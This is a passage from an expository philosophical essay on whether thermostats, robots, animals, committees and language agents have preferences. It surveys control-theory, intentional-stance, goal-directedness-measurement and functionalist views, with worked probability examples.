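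Some goals don't involve holding anything steady. An exchange between Hans Blom and Powers in Closed Loop (1993), a newsletter on control theory, mentions a high jumper, for whom only the greatest height counts, and a rocket to Mars that uses all its power for the whole trip, where the only thing to control is the exact point at which to turn around. A high jumper prefers a higher jump to a lower one, so the view has to count not only returning to a set point as steering, but also pushing as far as possible in some direction.

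People seem to do both, and to have many set points at once. One commenter on de Blanc's post, who favoured Powers's theory, suggested that we could define a person's utility as the smallest total error across all their control systems. But the commenter thought it would be ludicrous to expect this to predict behaviour, since most of the systems operate independently. If someone is cold and hungry, her set points for warmth and food don't determine whether she will light the fire or cook first. A preference compares two things, and a list of targets doesn't specify how to trade one against another. To recover a ranking, we have to observe what she does when she can't have both.

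### The robot that shoots at blue

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (Alexander, 2011) describes a robot that rolls forward, scans its surroundings with a camera and fires a laser at anything that registers as blue. Anyone watching would say that its goal is to rid the world of blue objects. But when someone brings in a grey projector that produces a blue hologram, the robot shoots the hologram, which has no effect, and ignores the projector. If someone covers its camera with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow looks blue, the robot doesn't resist or correct for the change afterwards, and shoots yellow objects instead.

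Giving the robot human-level intelligence in a separate module would not help either. The module could understand holograms perfectly and be horrified at what the lens had done, but the robot would keep shooting because its program contains no other behavior. Alexander concludes that the robot "is a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". If anyone had the goal of removing blue objects, it was the people who built the robot.

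A follower of Powers might say that the robot is controlling its camera reading rather than the world. That explains the lens case, where shooting yellow objects removes what the camera registers as blue. It doesn't explain the hologram case, where the reading stays high after every shot but the robot never tries anything else, such as turning away or shooting the projector. We can predict this behavior from the robot's rule, but not from either supposed target.

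Defenders of the steering view can reply that no system overcomes every obstacle. The robot removes real blue objects from many different rooms, so in Soares's sense it wants them gone to some small degree. Humans, like the robot, can stop producing the result they seemed to be steering toward when their circumstances change. Soares points out that aliens who watched early humans might have thought they were trying to have as many descendants as possible. The invention of birth control showed that they had been pursuing other things, such as good meals and company, which used to lead to descendants.

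The reply is right that one failure doesn't show that a system has no goal. But measuring the degree to which a system steers toward a goal requires a list of circumstances to test, and the view doesn't supply one. The robot scores well in a world of solid blue objects and badly in a world full of projectors. The birth control example raises a similar problem, because the aliens had no reason to include birth control in their tests before it was invented.

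### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

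Their worked example is a mouse that starts in the middle of an icy strip of three squares and can go left or right. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it goes left, 0.3. Suppose the experimenters make the ice so slippery that the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability only 0.25. Going left now gives it the 0.7 chance. A mouse that learns this and starts going left is acting for the sake of where it ends up.

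The same method can show what the mouse is trying to get. If the experimenters arrange things so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops adapting to changes in the ice. It therefore valued the right-hand square only as a way to get the cheese. To find out whether someone who heats a room cares about the room's temperature or the thermometer's reading, we could tell her that the thermometer is stuck at 20 and watch whether she still adjusts the heating. The two pills are a similar test, because they separate a friend's health from what you will believe about it.

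For the thermostat, the test is to rewire the heater so that it cools. At 19 degrees the switch closes, and it stays closed as the room keeps getting colder. By this definition the thermostat is not an agent, and the rule is the best description of what it was doing all along. Kenton and colleagues add that its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* does count as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. After training, the program's way of acting is fixed, and only retraining would adapt it. A trained system that could detect the change and adjust without retraining would count as an agent on its own.

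The blue-minimizing robot fails this test too. If its laser painted things blue instead of destroying them, it would keep firing and fill the room with blue, though its builders would have programmed it differently for such a laser. Kenton and colleagues agree with Alexander that the goal-directedness comes from the builders, but he would attribute it to the builders alone, while they would attribute it to the builders and the robot together.

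One of the first comments on Alexander's post made nearly the same point in 2011, that the robot's decisions don't depend on their effects. The discussion then turned to a variant by the computer scientist Wei Dai. His robot behaves just like the original, but it uses a simple model of the world, a grid of coloured cells. It predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and it chooses its shots because it assigns negative utility to blue. Unlike the original, it compares outcomes. But because it always predicts that shooting removes blue, it too would keep firing if its laser started painting things blue.

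Wei Dai's robot fails the test because it can't learn, not because it lacks a ranking of outcomes. Kenton and colleagues require that the system become aware of the change, as the mouse might through repeated trials. Their proof that the method correctly identifies agents also assumes that every agent responds optimally to each change. The test works well for people, whom we can tell about the change, and for mice, which we can train. But if a system doesn't adapt, the test can't show whether it doesn't care about the outcome or cares but has a fixed, false picture of what its actions do.

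## The view that preferences are part of the best interpretation of a system

We had to cite a belief as well as a preference to explain why Tony ate dinner at Bella Napoli and why Wei Dai's robot fired its shots. The third view therefore defines a system's preferences as the desires in whichever overall set of beliefs and desires best predicts what it does.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett is the best-known defender of this view. In *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), he writes mostly about belief, but he treats desires the same way and counts preferences and goals as desires.

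### Three ways to predict

Dennett describes three strategies for prediction, which he calls stances. Someone who takes the physical stance works out what a thing is made of and applies the laws of physics, as a cook does roughly when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that a thing will do what it was designed to do. This lets us predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, it may no longer work as designed, and we have to go back to the physical stance.

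When we take the intentional stance toward a system, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predict that it will do what would further its desires if its beliefs were true. By default, we assume that it believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that it has had a chance to learn from experience. We assume that people want survival, food, comfort and the like, and whatever they think are the best means to these. A false belief or a self-destructive desire needs a special explanation.

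Dennett applies this strategy widely. It helps people trap animals and play against chess computers. It even works a little for lightning, which an electrician told him always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths. Dennett declines to divide these cases into things that really have beliefs and things we only treat as if they did. He does exclude the lectern in his lecture room. We could correctly predict that it won't move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, but we already knew it wouldn't move and chose the belief and desire to fit.

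The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that Martians might be able to predict every human movement by calculating the paths of particles. They would not need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer doesn't need it to predict a thermostat, so perhaps from their point of view we would have no beliefs or desires. Dennett answers that they would be missing a real pattern in the world. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians could predict each movement of his fingers. But they would not see what those movements have in common with the countless others, by him or by another broker, that would have had the same effect on the market.

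In another of his examples, a woman answers the phone and tells her caller to pick up some wine, since he is bringing the boss to dinner. A human listener predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. A Martian can make the same prediction only by tracking an enormous number of physical events, including a near-collision five miles away, so the human's success would look like magic to the Martian.

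### What a thermostat believes

Dennett treats the thermostat as about the simplest case worth considering. All we can attribute to it is a belief that something is too high or too low. We might grant it half a dozen specific beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but it has no concept of a boiler, and the same mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train.

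Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. We let it see people shivering and hear them complain, and we teach it enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is cold. It also buys its own fuel and checks the weather stripping. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs it could do without being rebuilt, until in practice the only reasonable interpretation is that it has beliefs about the heat in this room. Dennett thinks real beliefs don't begin at any particular point in this process.

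This suggests an answer to the puzzle about the candle. Perhaps there is no fact about whether the simple thermostat wants a warm room or a reading of 20, because nothing about it settles the question. The improved thermostat would detect people shivering beside the candle, and if it then turned on the heat, we would have a reason to say it cared about the room.

The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that even a thermostat can be said to have beliefs. He held that we may ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. A thermostat could then believe that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. McCarthy granted that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, but he thought that such a simple case makes it clearer what ascribing a belief involves.

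The philosopher John Searle replied in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that any theory that denies this is thereby refuted. His reply has some force against anyone who claims to have discovered that thermostats believe things just as we do. But it is weak as an argument about definitions, because it assumes what is in dispute.

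Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives a reason for excluding thermostats that doesn't simply assume they lack wants. He would attribute wants to a system only where doing so unifies behaviour that no simpler description unifies. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. Another animal might respond to many different sights and smells with many different movements, which might have nothing in common except that each is something it can do to get food. We then need the notion of getting food to describe what the animal does. The simple thermostat fails this condition, while Dennett's improved one probably meets it. Bennett accepts that the condition is a matter of degree, but points out that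 some things can still fail to meet it at all.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a way to calculate which stance to take. It leaves out the design stance and compares two families of hypotheses about a system. A device hypothesis directly specifies what the system does in response to each input. An agent hypothesis specifies a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best available action for reaching it. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to the behaviour we observe. Let *A* be the average of these probabilities over the agent hypotheses and *D* the average over the device hypotheses, with each hypothesis weighted by how plausible we found it beforehand. If we initially thought the two families equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent as *A* / (*A* + *D*).

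Suppose a mouse comes to a fork four times. The cheese is on the right, left, right and right, with water always on the other side, and the mouse goes right, left, right and right. We consider four equally simple hypotheses, each of which allows for a mistake one time in ten:

| Hypothesis | Family | Probability of these four turns |
|---|---|---|
| It turns right | Device | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0729 |
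| It turns left | Device | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0009 |
| It wants cheese | Agent | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561 |
| It wants water | Agent | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 |

The device average is 0.0369 and the agent average is 0.3281, so the probability that the mouse is an agent is 0.3281 / (0.0369 + 0.3281), or about 90 per cent.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to what was in front of it and to its own last move, which still allows about 10<sup>14</sup> different fixed rules. An agent could have any of four goals, one for each balloon. The odds here follow from the probabilities they report:

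| What the triangle did | Verdict | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient route was stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and few simple rules would have led there. The method classified the random walk as a device only because it had to choose between two families, neither of which predicted the walk well.

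For a thermostat, the two families have nearly equal weight, because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. In the general version of the theory, each extra bit needed to write down a hypothesis halves its initial weight, so a difference of two bits would mean odds of only 4 to 1. The rule and the goal predict the same behaviour, so watching the thermostat for longer wouldn't change the odds.

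A falling stone is clearly a device rather than an agent, since a desire to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without looking ahead is easier to describe as an agent. It only reacts to the board, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Kenton and colleagues' test would probably count such a fixed network as an agent only together with its training. On the interpretive view, it can be an agent on its own if that description is shorter and predicts its behavior better.

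### Beliefs and goals that fit exactly

Another approach is to check whether an interpretation is consistent with how a system works, instead of whether it predicts better than a rival. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, consider a machine with internal states, inputs and outputs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent must act without seeing the true state of the world, and its rewards depend on both that state and its actions. To interpret the machine as solving such a problem, we assign each internal state a belief, meaning a set of probabilities for the possible states of the world. The assignment must meet two conditions. After each input, the machine must move to a state whose assigned belief is the one Bayes' rule gives. Its output in each state must also be the best action given the belief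 assigned to that state.

The worked example uses a problem that the engineer Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which we interpret as its probability that the world is in condition 1 rather than condition 2. It outputs action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Suppose the number is 0. The machine is then sure that the world is in condition 2, and it takes action 1. In Sondik's problem, the world is equally likely to be in either condition after this action, and one of the possible signals has a probability of 0.2 in condition 1 and 0.6 in condition 2. If the machine receives that signal, Bayes' rule gives condition 1 a probability of (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25. The machine's state does change to 0.25, and its next output is action 2.

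Biehl and Virgo require these beliefs to be consistent, but not necessarily true. The machine could be in a world nothing like Sondik's and still qualify, much as Wei Dai's robot could be wrong about its laser. Biehl and Virgo also require the machine to update its beliefs exactly. People don't do this, so it can't serve as a general definition of having preferences, and they offer it only as one example of a precise notion of an agent.

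McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, interpret a system using only its outward behaviour. They describe a goal as an event, called success, that may or may not happen at each step. A system fits an interpretation if its actions maximize the probability that success happens at least once, given the beliefs about the world that the interpretation attributes to it.

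This means that an agent's apparent beliefs can be partly a product of its goal. Suppose that after its first step an agent is in one of two places that look the same to it. If it is in the first, which has a probability of 0.9, it has already succeeded, and action A would bring a second success. If it is in the second, it has not succeeded yet and needs action B. It should choose B, because its choice matters only if it is in the second place. An observer who saw this choice might conclude that the agent was sure it was in the second place.

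McGregor and colleagues' main result is that any system that behaves deterministically has an interpretation of this kind for which its behaviour is the only optimal one. The interpretation is constructed by supposing the system believes that any departure from its actual behaviour would make success permanently impossible. This works even for the lectern or a stone. McGregor and colleagues agree that such interpretations are rarely if ever useful, but they don't yet have a way to rank interpretations as better or worse. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), which contains the proofs, questions whether the method Orseau and colleagues propose can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle. The result shows that consistency alone excludes almost nothing. It doesn't undermine a comparison that penalizes complicated interpretations, because a goal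 that lists every action the system will take is at least as long as the device description it competes with.

### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. They start with a candidate utility function. For each level of average utility that a system could reach, they take the most random behaviour that reaches it, so as to assume nothing about the system beyond how well it does. Of these models, they choose the one that best predicts the system's actual choices, and compare it with guessing at random:

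score = the highest value, over all these models *q*, of the average of Σ [log *q*(*d*) − log(1/*n*)]

Here *d* is the option the system takes, *n* is the number of options, and the sum covers all its decisions. The average is over the system's actual behaviour.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on one side and goes toward it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The best model also assigns a probability of 0.8 to going toward the cheese, so the average log probability of the mouse's choices is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always fled from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the score measures how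 well the utility function predicts behaviour, whether the mouse seeks the cheese or avoids it.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that measures like this fail when nothing the mouse does affects the outcome. If there is no cheese, or if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, every behaviour is equally optimal, including wandering at random. But the formula scores every behaviour 0 in these cases, which seems right because there is no evidence of a goal.

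A more serious limitation is that the score depends on which variables the candidate goals may refer to. If they may refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and say it would therefore not be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it outputs.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for a measure that is easier to compute. They generate some behaviours at random, and others by choosing a random reward and finding near-optimal behaviour for it. They then train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. If the classifier assigns a new system a 0.8 probability of being the near-optimal kind, the system's goal-directedness is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A variant uses rewards that are zero almost everywhere, since earning any reward then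 takes more planning.

The classifiers found differences between the groups, but it is unclear whether these are differences in goal-directedness. In a taxi-driving game, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each trained driver's policy so that it got stuck in loops, and the classifiers rated the damaged drivers about as goal-directed as before. They also compared versions of the language model Llama-2-7B trained on every word-piece of a text with versions trained on only one or ten. A classifier could distinguish these versions by their internal activity, even on a new set of maths problems, but the differences it detected may reflect only how the versions were trained, and not whether one pursues goals more than another.

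### Does the answer depend on who is asking?

All these methods need an observer to supply a list of hypotheses and their initial weights. In the example of the mouse at the fork, suppose we add a third device hypothesis, that the mouse turns toward the stronger smell of cheese nine times in ten. The probability that the mouse is an agent falls from 90 to 57 per cent. More trials of the same sort would raise it only to 60 per cent, which reflects only the initial weights. If we had instead considered water but not cheese as a possible goal, the probability would have been under 1 per cent.

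The same thing happened in the grid. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another, it counted overwhelmingly as an agent if the agent hypotheses allowed a change of goal. If they didn't, the device hypotheses fitted better.

Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective, but they can reply that the initial weights matter less as evidence accumulates, as long as the list includes a good description and the hypotheses make different predictions. This is a good reply about the triangle, because the observer left out a hypothesis and can add it. It doesn't help with the thermostat or with the mouse that may be following a smell. In such cases, "agent" and "device" describe the same behaviour, and nothing we observe from outside favours either description.

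A related worry is that ignorant observers will see more agents. People who don't understand thermostats may find it useful to say that the thermostat wants the room warmer, while engineers don't need to. The same problem appears in the mathematics if an observer with limited computing power penalizes device descriptions that take long to run, but doesn't penalize agent hypotheses for the computation needed to find the best action. Everything may then start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting for this by doubling the penalty on complicated goals. If neither kind of hypothesis is penalized for computation, a device description can include a general-purpose planner, so no agent hypothesis can beat the best device description by more than a fixed margin.

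Dennett replies that we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works if we do is an objective fact. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not objective, because any measurement of it reveals only a relation between a system and the framework used to model it. But a relation can be objective. For example, whether a substance dissolves depends on the liquid and is not a matter of opinion. Dennett's reply therefore succeeds, as long as we specify the observer and the hypotheses.

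It does fit badly with his treatment of the lectern, which he excluded because the stance told us nothing we didn't already know. An engineer could exclude a thermostat for the same reason, and a Martian could exclude a stockbroker. Bennett's condition avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how much the observer knows. One simple physical description covers everything a lectern does, and another covers everything a thermostat does, but even a Martian has no such description of all the ways to order 500 shares.

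### Several interpretations at once

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It would take the same route through the maze in each case. Further tests, such as swapping the cheese for other food, can rule out some of these goals, but there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested.

Dennett accepts that two interpretations may fit equally well and better than any others, in which case there is no fact about which is correct, although it is a fact that they tie. He thinks this hardly matters in practice for people, and cites McCarthy's comparison with codebreaking. A short coded message may have several unrelated solutions, but a long one is very unlikely to. The comparison holds only if the key is short, because if the key can be as long as the message, the message can be decoded as any other of the same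 length. McGregor and colleagues' trivial interpretations are like these long keys, which is another reason to require interpretations to be simple.

Interpretations that fit a system equally well may still differ over fine detail, and Dennett suggests that language produces some of the precision we expect to find in desires. Without words, nobody could attribute to someone a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. But words can also make our desires more specific than they were. If a customer asks for baked beans and the waiter says, "How many?", any answer will express a preference that the customer probably didn't have before. On this view, a mouse may want cheese without there being any fact about whether it prefers cheddar to brie, and a person's preferences may have similar gaps until someone asks about them.

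The hardest case is the two blue-shooting robots, Alexander's original and Wei Dai's variant, which behave alike in every situation. An interpretation based on behaviour alone has to give them the same preferences. We could interpret both as wanting to eliminate blue and being wrong about what their lasers do, or as just wanting to fire at blue things, which requires no false belief. Dennett thinks that once the intentional stance works for a system, we look for inner states to interpret as representations. He doesn't treat those representations as a precondition for having desires. But Wei Dai's robot contains a model of the world and a number for each outcome, and the original contains neither. Anyone who thinks this difference matters to what the robots want needs a definition of preferences that refers to what is inside them.

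## The view that preferences are inner states that do a certain job

The last of the four views holds that a preference is a state inside an agent that helps to cause its choices, so the difference between the two blue-shooting robots matters. The same state can lead to different choices when it combines with different beliefs, so this view avoids the arguments from belief and causality against treating preferences as choices. Its defenders disagree about what the inner state has to do, and so about which systems can have preferences.

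### Judging one thing better, all told

Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, lists four things people mean by "prefer". When he says that his dog Itzhak prefers ground beef to dry food, he means that the dog enjoys beef more. When people say that a hiring policy prefers members of a minority, they mean that it gives them a better chance, not that anyone likes them better. A waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer soup or salad wants to know which she will choose. When Margaret Thatcher preferred one policy to another, she judged it to be better. Hausman argues that economists mostly use the word in this last sense, and that they should. He calls preferences of this kind total comparative evaluations.

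An evaluation is total if it takes account of everything the agent considers relevant. Thatcher might have objected to state health care on ideological grounds and still have seen political reasons to strengthen the National Health Service. Each of these evaluations is partial, and she has a total one only once she has settled which consideration outweighs the other. Apart from her beliefs and the limits on what she can do, anything that influences her choice, including her moral commitments, must do so by affecting her total ranking of the options. This ranking and her beliefs therefore together determine what she chooses.

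In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), the philosopher Erik Angner objects that economists don't mean this by "preferences" and don't need an explicit definition at all. He argues in part that nobody could weigh every consideration for every pair of options. Hausman replies that a complete ranking is an idealization, and that a total evaluation can rest on ignorance or a whim. By "evaluation" he means only a ranking that influences choice, however the agent arrived at it.

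The reply deals with the worry about mental effort, but it makes the definition much weaker than talk of judgment suggests. If any ranking that influences choice is an evaluation, Itzhak's liking for beef may be one too. Angner may be right that economists can do without a definition, but someone who wants to know whether a mink or a machine has preferences needs one.

### As real as electrons

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences to electrons. Nobody observes an electron directly, but physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories require them. Dietrich and List argue that the same reasoning applies to preferences:

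1. Our best theories of economic decisions contain relations or functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs, and the theories could not be true without them.
2. In a normal science, we provisionally accept whatever our best theories could not be true without, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

It follows that we should provisionally treat preferences as real.

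A sceptic could answer that the theories require only a mathematical ordering, which need not be a state of anyone's mind. Dietrich and List reply by appealing to functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays. Beliefs represent the world from the agent's perspective, and preferences motivate its actions. Their argument relies only on the weaker claim that playing such a role is a sign of a mental state, so it leaves open whether mental states have other essential features.

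They don't think economists should replace preferences with brain processes. Like Dennett, they point out that physical descriptions are too unwieldy for predicting what an animal or a person will do. If a cat comes to the kitchen because it wants to eat and believes there is food there, we can predict, without tracing its neurons, that it will go to the living room once it smells food there instead.

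Appealing to inner states also lets us distinguish explanations that fit the same choices. Dietrich and List discuss Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who takes the medium apple when there are a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small one when the large one is gone. No ranking of the apples fits both choices. He may be following a rule of politeness, or he may have complicated preferences about apples in particular settings. Even if both explanations imply the same choices at dinner, they differ on what he is thinking, and what he says about his reasons or does elsewhere could support one over the other.

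The electron argument is only as strong as our theory of the system it is applied to. Decision theory may be our best theory of a shopper, even though it idealizes her. We have a better theory of a thermostat, which explains its behavior with a sensor and a switch and no preferences, so the argument gives us no reason to believe it has any. Even for people, the argument may not show that they have a ranking of their options. Thoma's coffee drinker wanted a pleasant taste and calm nerves, and those two desires could produce all her choices without a further state ranking coffee against tea.

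### A committee that prefers in circles

Guala agrees that preferences are real and help to explain choices, but denies that they are always mental. He compares them to solubility. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water, and we can know this without knowing the chemistry behind it. A preference is likewise a disposition to choose in a certain way given certain beliefs. Something about the agent underlies the disposition, but it need not be the same thing each time. Suppose Tony once fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza. The next time someone offers him one, he refuses out of disgust. The time after that, he remembers being ill and decides against it, and later he refuses out of habit. He has the same preference throughout, although three different mechanisms produce his refusals.

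Guala's main example compares a car buyer with a university hiring committee. The buyer ranks three cars, X, Y and Z, by comfort, speed and price. The committee's three members each rank three candidates. All these rankings run from best to worst:

| Car buyer | Hiring committee |
|---|---|
| Comfort: X, Y, Z | One member: Smith, Jones, Brown |
| Speed: Z, X, Y | Another member: Brown, Smith, Jones |
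| Price: Y, Z, X | The remaining member: Jones, Brown, Smith |

A car buyer saves effort by comparing two cars at a time and picking the one that is better in more respects. Car X beats car Y on comfort and speed, Y beats Z on comfort and price, and Z beats X on speed and price, so the buyer's preferences go in a circle. University rules require a committee to vote on two candidates at a time. Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one, so the committee's votes also go in a circle.

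The two circles have the same form but different causes. The buyer's comes from a mental shortcut, and presenting the cars differently might remove it. Each committee member has an orderly ranking, so the committee's circle comes from the voting rules, and the university would have to change those to remove it. Guala's slogan is "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans". He treats the committee's beliefs in the same way. They consist of the information in its files, and the rules may exclude a fact that every member knows.

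A functionalist could accept all this and conclude that committees have mental states too. Guala replies that extending the word "mental" this far would be useful only if a single science could explain the preferences of people, groups, crabs and robots, and he doubts that one will. Both sides can say that the committee has preferences, so they disagree more about how to divide up the sciences than about what has preferences. Hausman has conceded to Guala that his own account covers only human preferences.

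### How demanding is the job?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *AI Wellbeing* that we can't use functionalism to tell which systems have desires until someone specifies the role that desires play. The philosopher David Lewis proposed collecting the commonplaces of everyday psychology, such as that people try to get what they want, and looking for whatever states make them true. Psychofunctionalists instead take the role from a scientific theory of human cognition. This makes the role more precise, but it may exclude anything that doesn't work the way people do, which is why critics call psychofunctionalism chauvinistic.

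On a loose description of the job, a preference is any state that produces action when combined with a state that registers how things are. A thermostat's setting meets this description. A reading of 19 degrees turns the heater on if the thermostat is set to 20, but not if it is set to 18.

A stricter description has three parts:

- The state combines with many different beliefs to produce different actions.
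- The agent can weigh it against other states of the same kind. Tony might give up Vesuvio if it charged five dollars more for his favourite pizza.
- The state can misfire, as when someone who prefers tea picks up a cup of coffee by mistake.

A thermostat's setting combines with only one kind of reading, and the device has nothing to weigh it against. If a candle heats the sensor, the thermostat misfires only if its setting is about the room's temperature rather than the sensor's reading, and nothing in the device determines which of these it is about.

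The strict definition could include some insects and exclude others. Suppose a fly extends its mouthparts whenever its feet touch sugar. This is no more flexible than the behaviour of Bennett's sea creature, so the definition would exclude the fly if this reflex were all it had. Suppose another insect remembers where it found sugar, takes a new route when the old one is blocked, and crosses a hot surface to reach strong syrup but not weak syrup. This insect seems to combine a want for sugar with different information and to weigh that want against avoiding heat. Guala mentions evidence of weighing in hermit crabs, which are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one when they receive electric shocks. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that earthworms have beliefs and desires, because there are probably simpler explanations of what they do.

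The committee meets all three conditions. It makes different offers depending on what is in the files, it can trade off teaching ability against research, and a forged reference could lead it to appoint someone it would otherwise have rejected. Under the strict definition, then, a committee has preferences and a simple fly does not. Anyone who thinks the fly has preferences and the committee doesn't probably believes that a state must do more than a certain job to count as a preference.

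### Does preferring require feeling?

The obvious way to define this job is in terms of feeling. On the hedonic theory of desire, to want something to be true is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true. Preference might be defined in a similar way, so that someone prefers tea to coffee if having tea would please her more. She need not be feeling anything now, so she can prefer tea even while she is asleep. This is close to what Hausman meant when he said that his dog prefers beef.

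Cases of compulsion give one reason to hold such a view. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. The state causes him to act, but it would be odd to say that he wants the radios on the way people want tea. Chris Heathwood, another philosopher, distinguishes being disposed to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. If attraction is a feeling, no description of a state's causal job will capture it.

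Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that attraction may be a matter of function after all. Perhaps someone is attracted to an action when they reach it by reasoning from their basic goals, while a compulsion bypasses that reasoning. But if the man with the radios starts to plan, finding out which houses have radios and buying a ladder to reach them, he is reasoning normally from a basic goal, and his case seems just as strange. A functional account would need a further claim, perhaps that he would give up the goal if he thought about it.

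The radio case is still weak evidence that *preference* requires feeling. Heathwood uses the distinction to decide which desires make a person's life better when satisfied, and he allows that there is a behavioural sense in which people want whatever they are disposed to get. One could consistently say that the man prefers the radios on but gains nothing from having them on.

Other cases suggest that a preference need not involve feeling. Someone who keeps a promise out of duty may take no pleasure in it, although she clearly preferred keeping it to breaking it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that if aliens visited us, we could probably know that they had desires while still being unsure whether they were conscious. The promise case is a good objection to the view that preferences require pleasure, but a weaker objection to the view that they require some kind of feeling, since a sense of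 duty may be a feeling. The alien case shows at most that we can recognize a creature's desires without first settling whether it feels. Eric Schwitzgebel's view of belief suggests a compromise. He holds that a being that acts and thinks like a believer but has no experiences is a borderline case of a believer, and we could say the same about preference.

The table compares the requirements. Several verdicts depend on how we fill in the details:

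| What a preference requires | Thermostat | Insect | Committee | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state that combines with information to produce action | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A belief-dependent disposition (Guala) | Only if a reading is a belief | Probably | Yes | Yes, if it is stable enough |
| The strict job | No | Depends on the species | Yes | Disputed |
| A total comparative evaluation (Hausman) | No | Probably not | Only if a vote is a judgment | Disputed |
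| A disposition to feel | Presumably not | Unknown | Presumably not | Unknown |

### Agents that keep their goals in a text file

Functionalism allows for machine preferences in principle. *Against Coercion* (2026) states that an AI with internal states functionally identical to human desires has desires, but that whether current models have such states is a more complex question.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that language agents already have preferences. A language agent is a language model inside a larger program that stores observations, goals and plans as text and supplies them to the model when the agent has to act. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like, and changed the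 plans to fit their answers.

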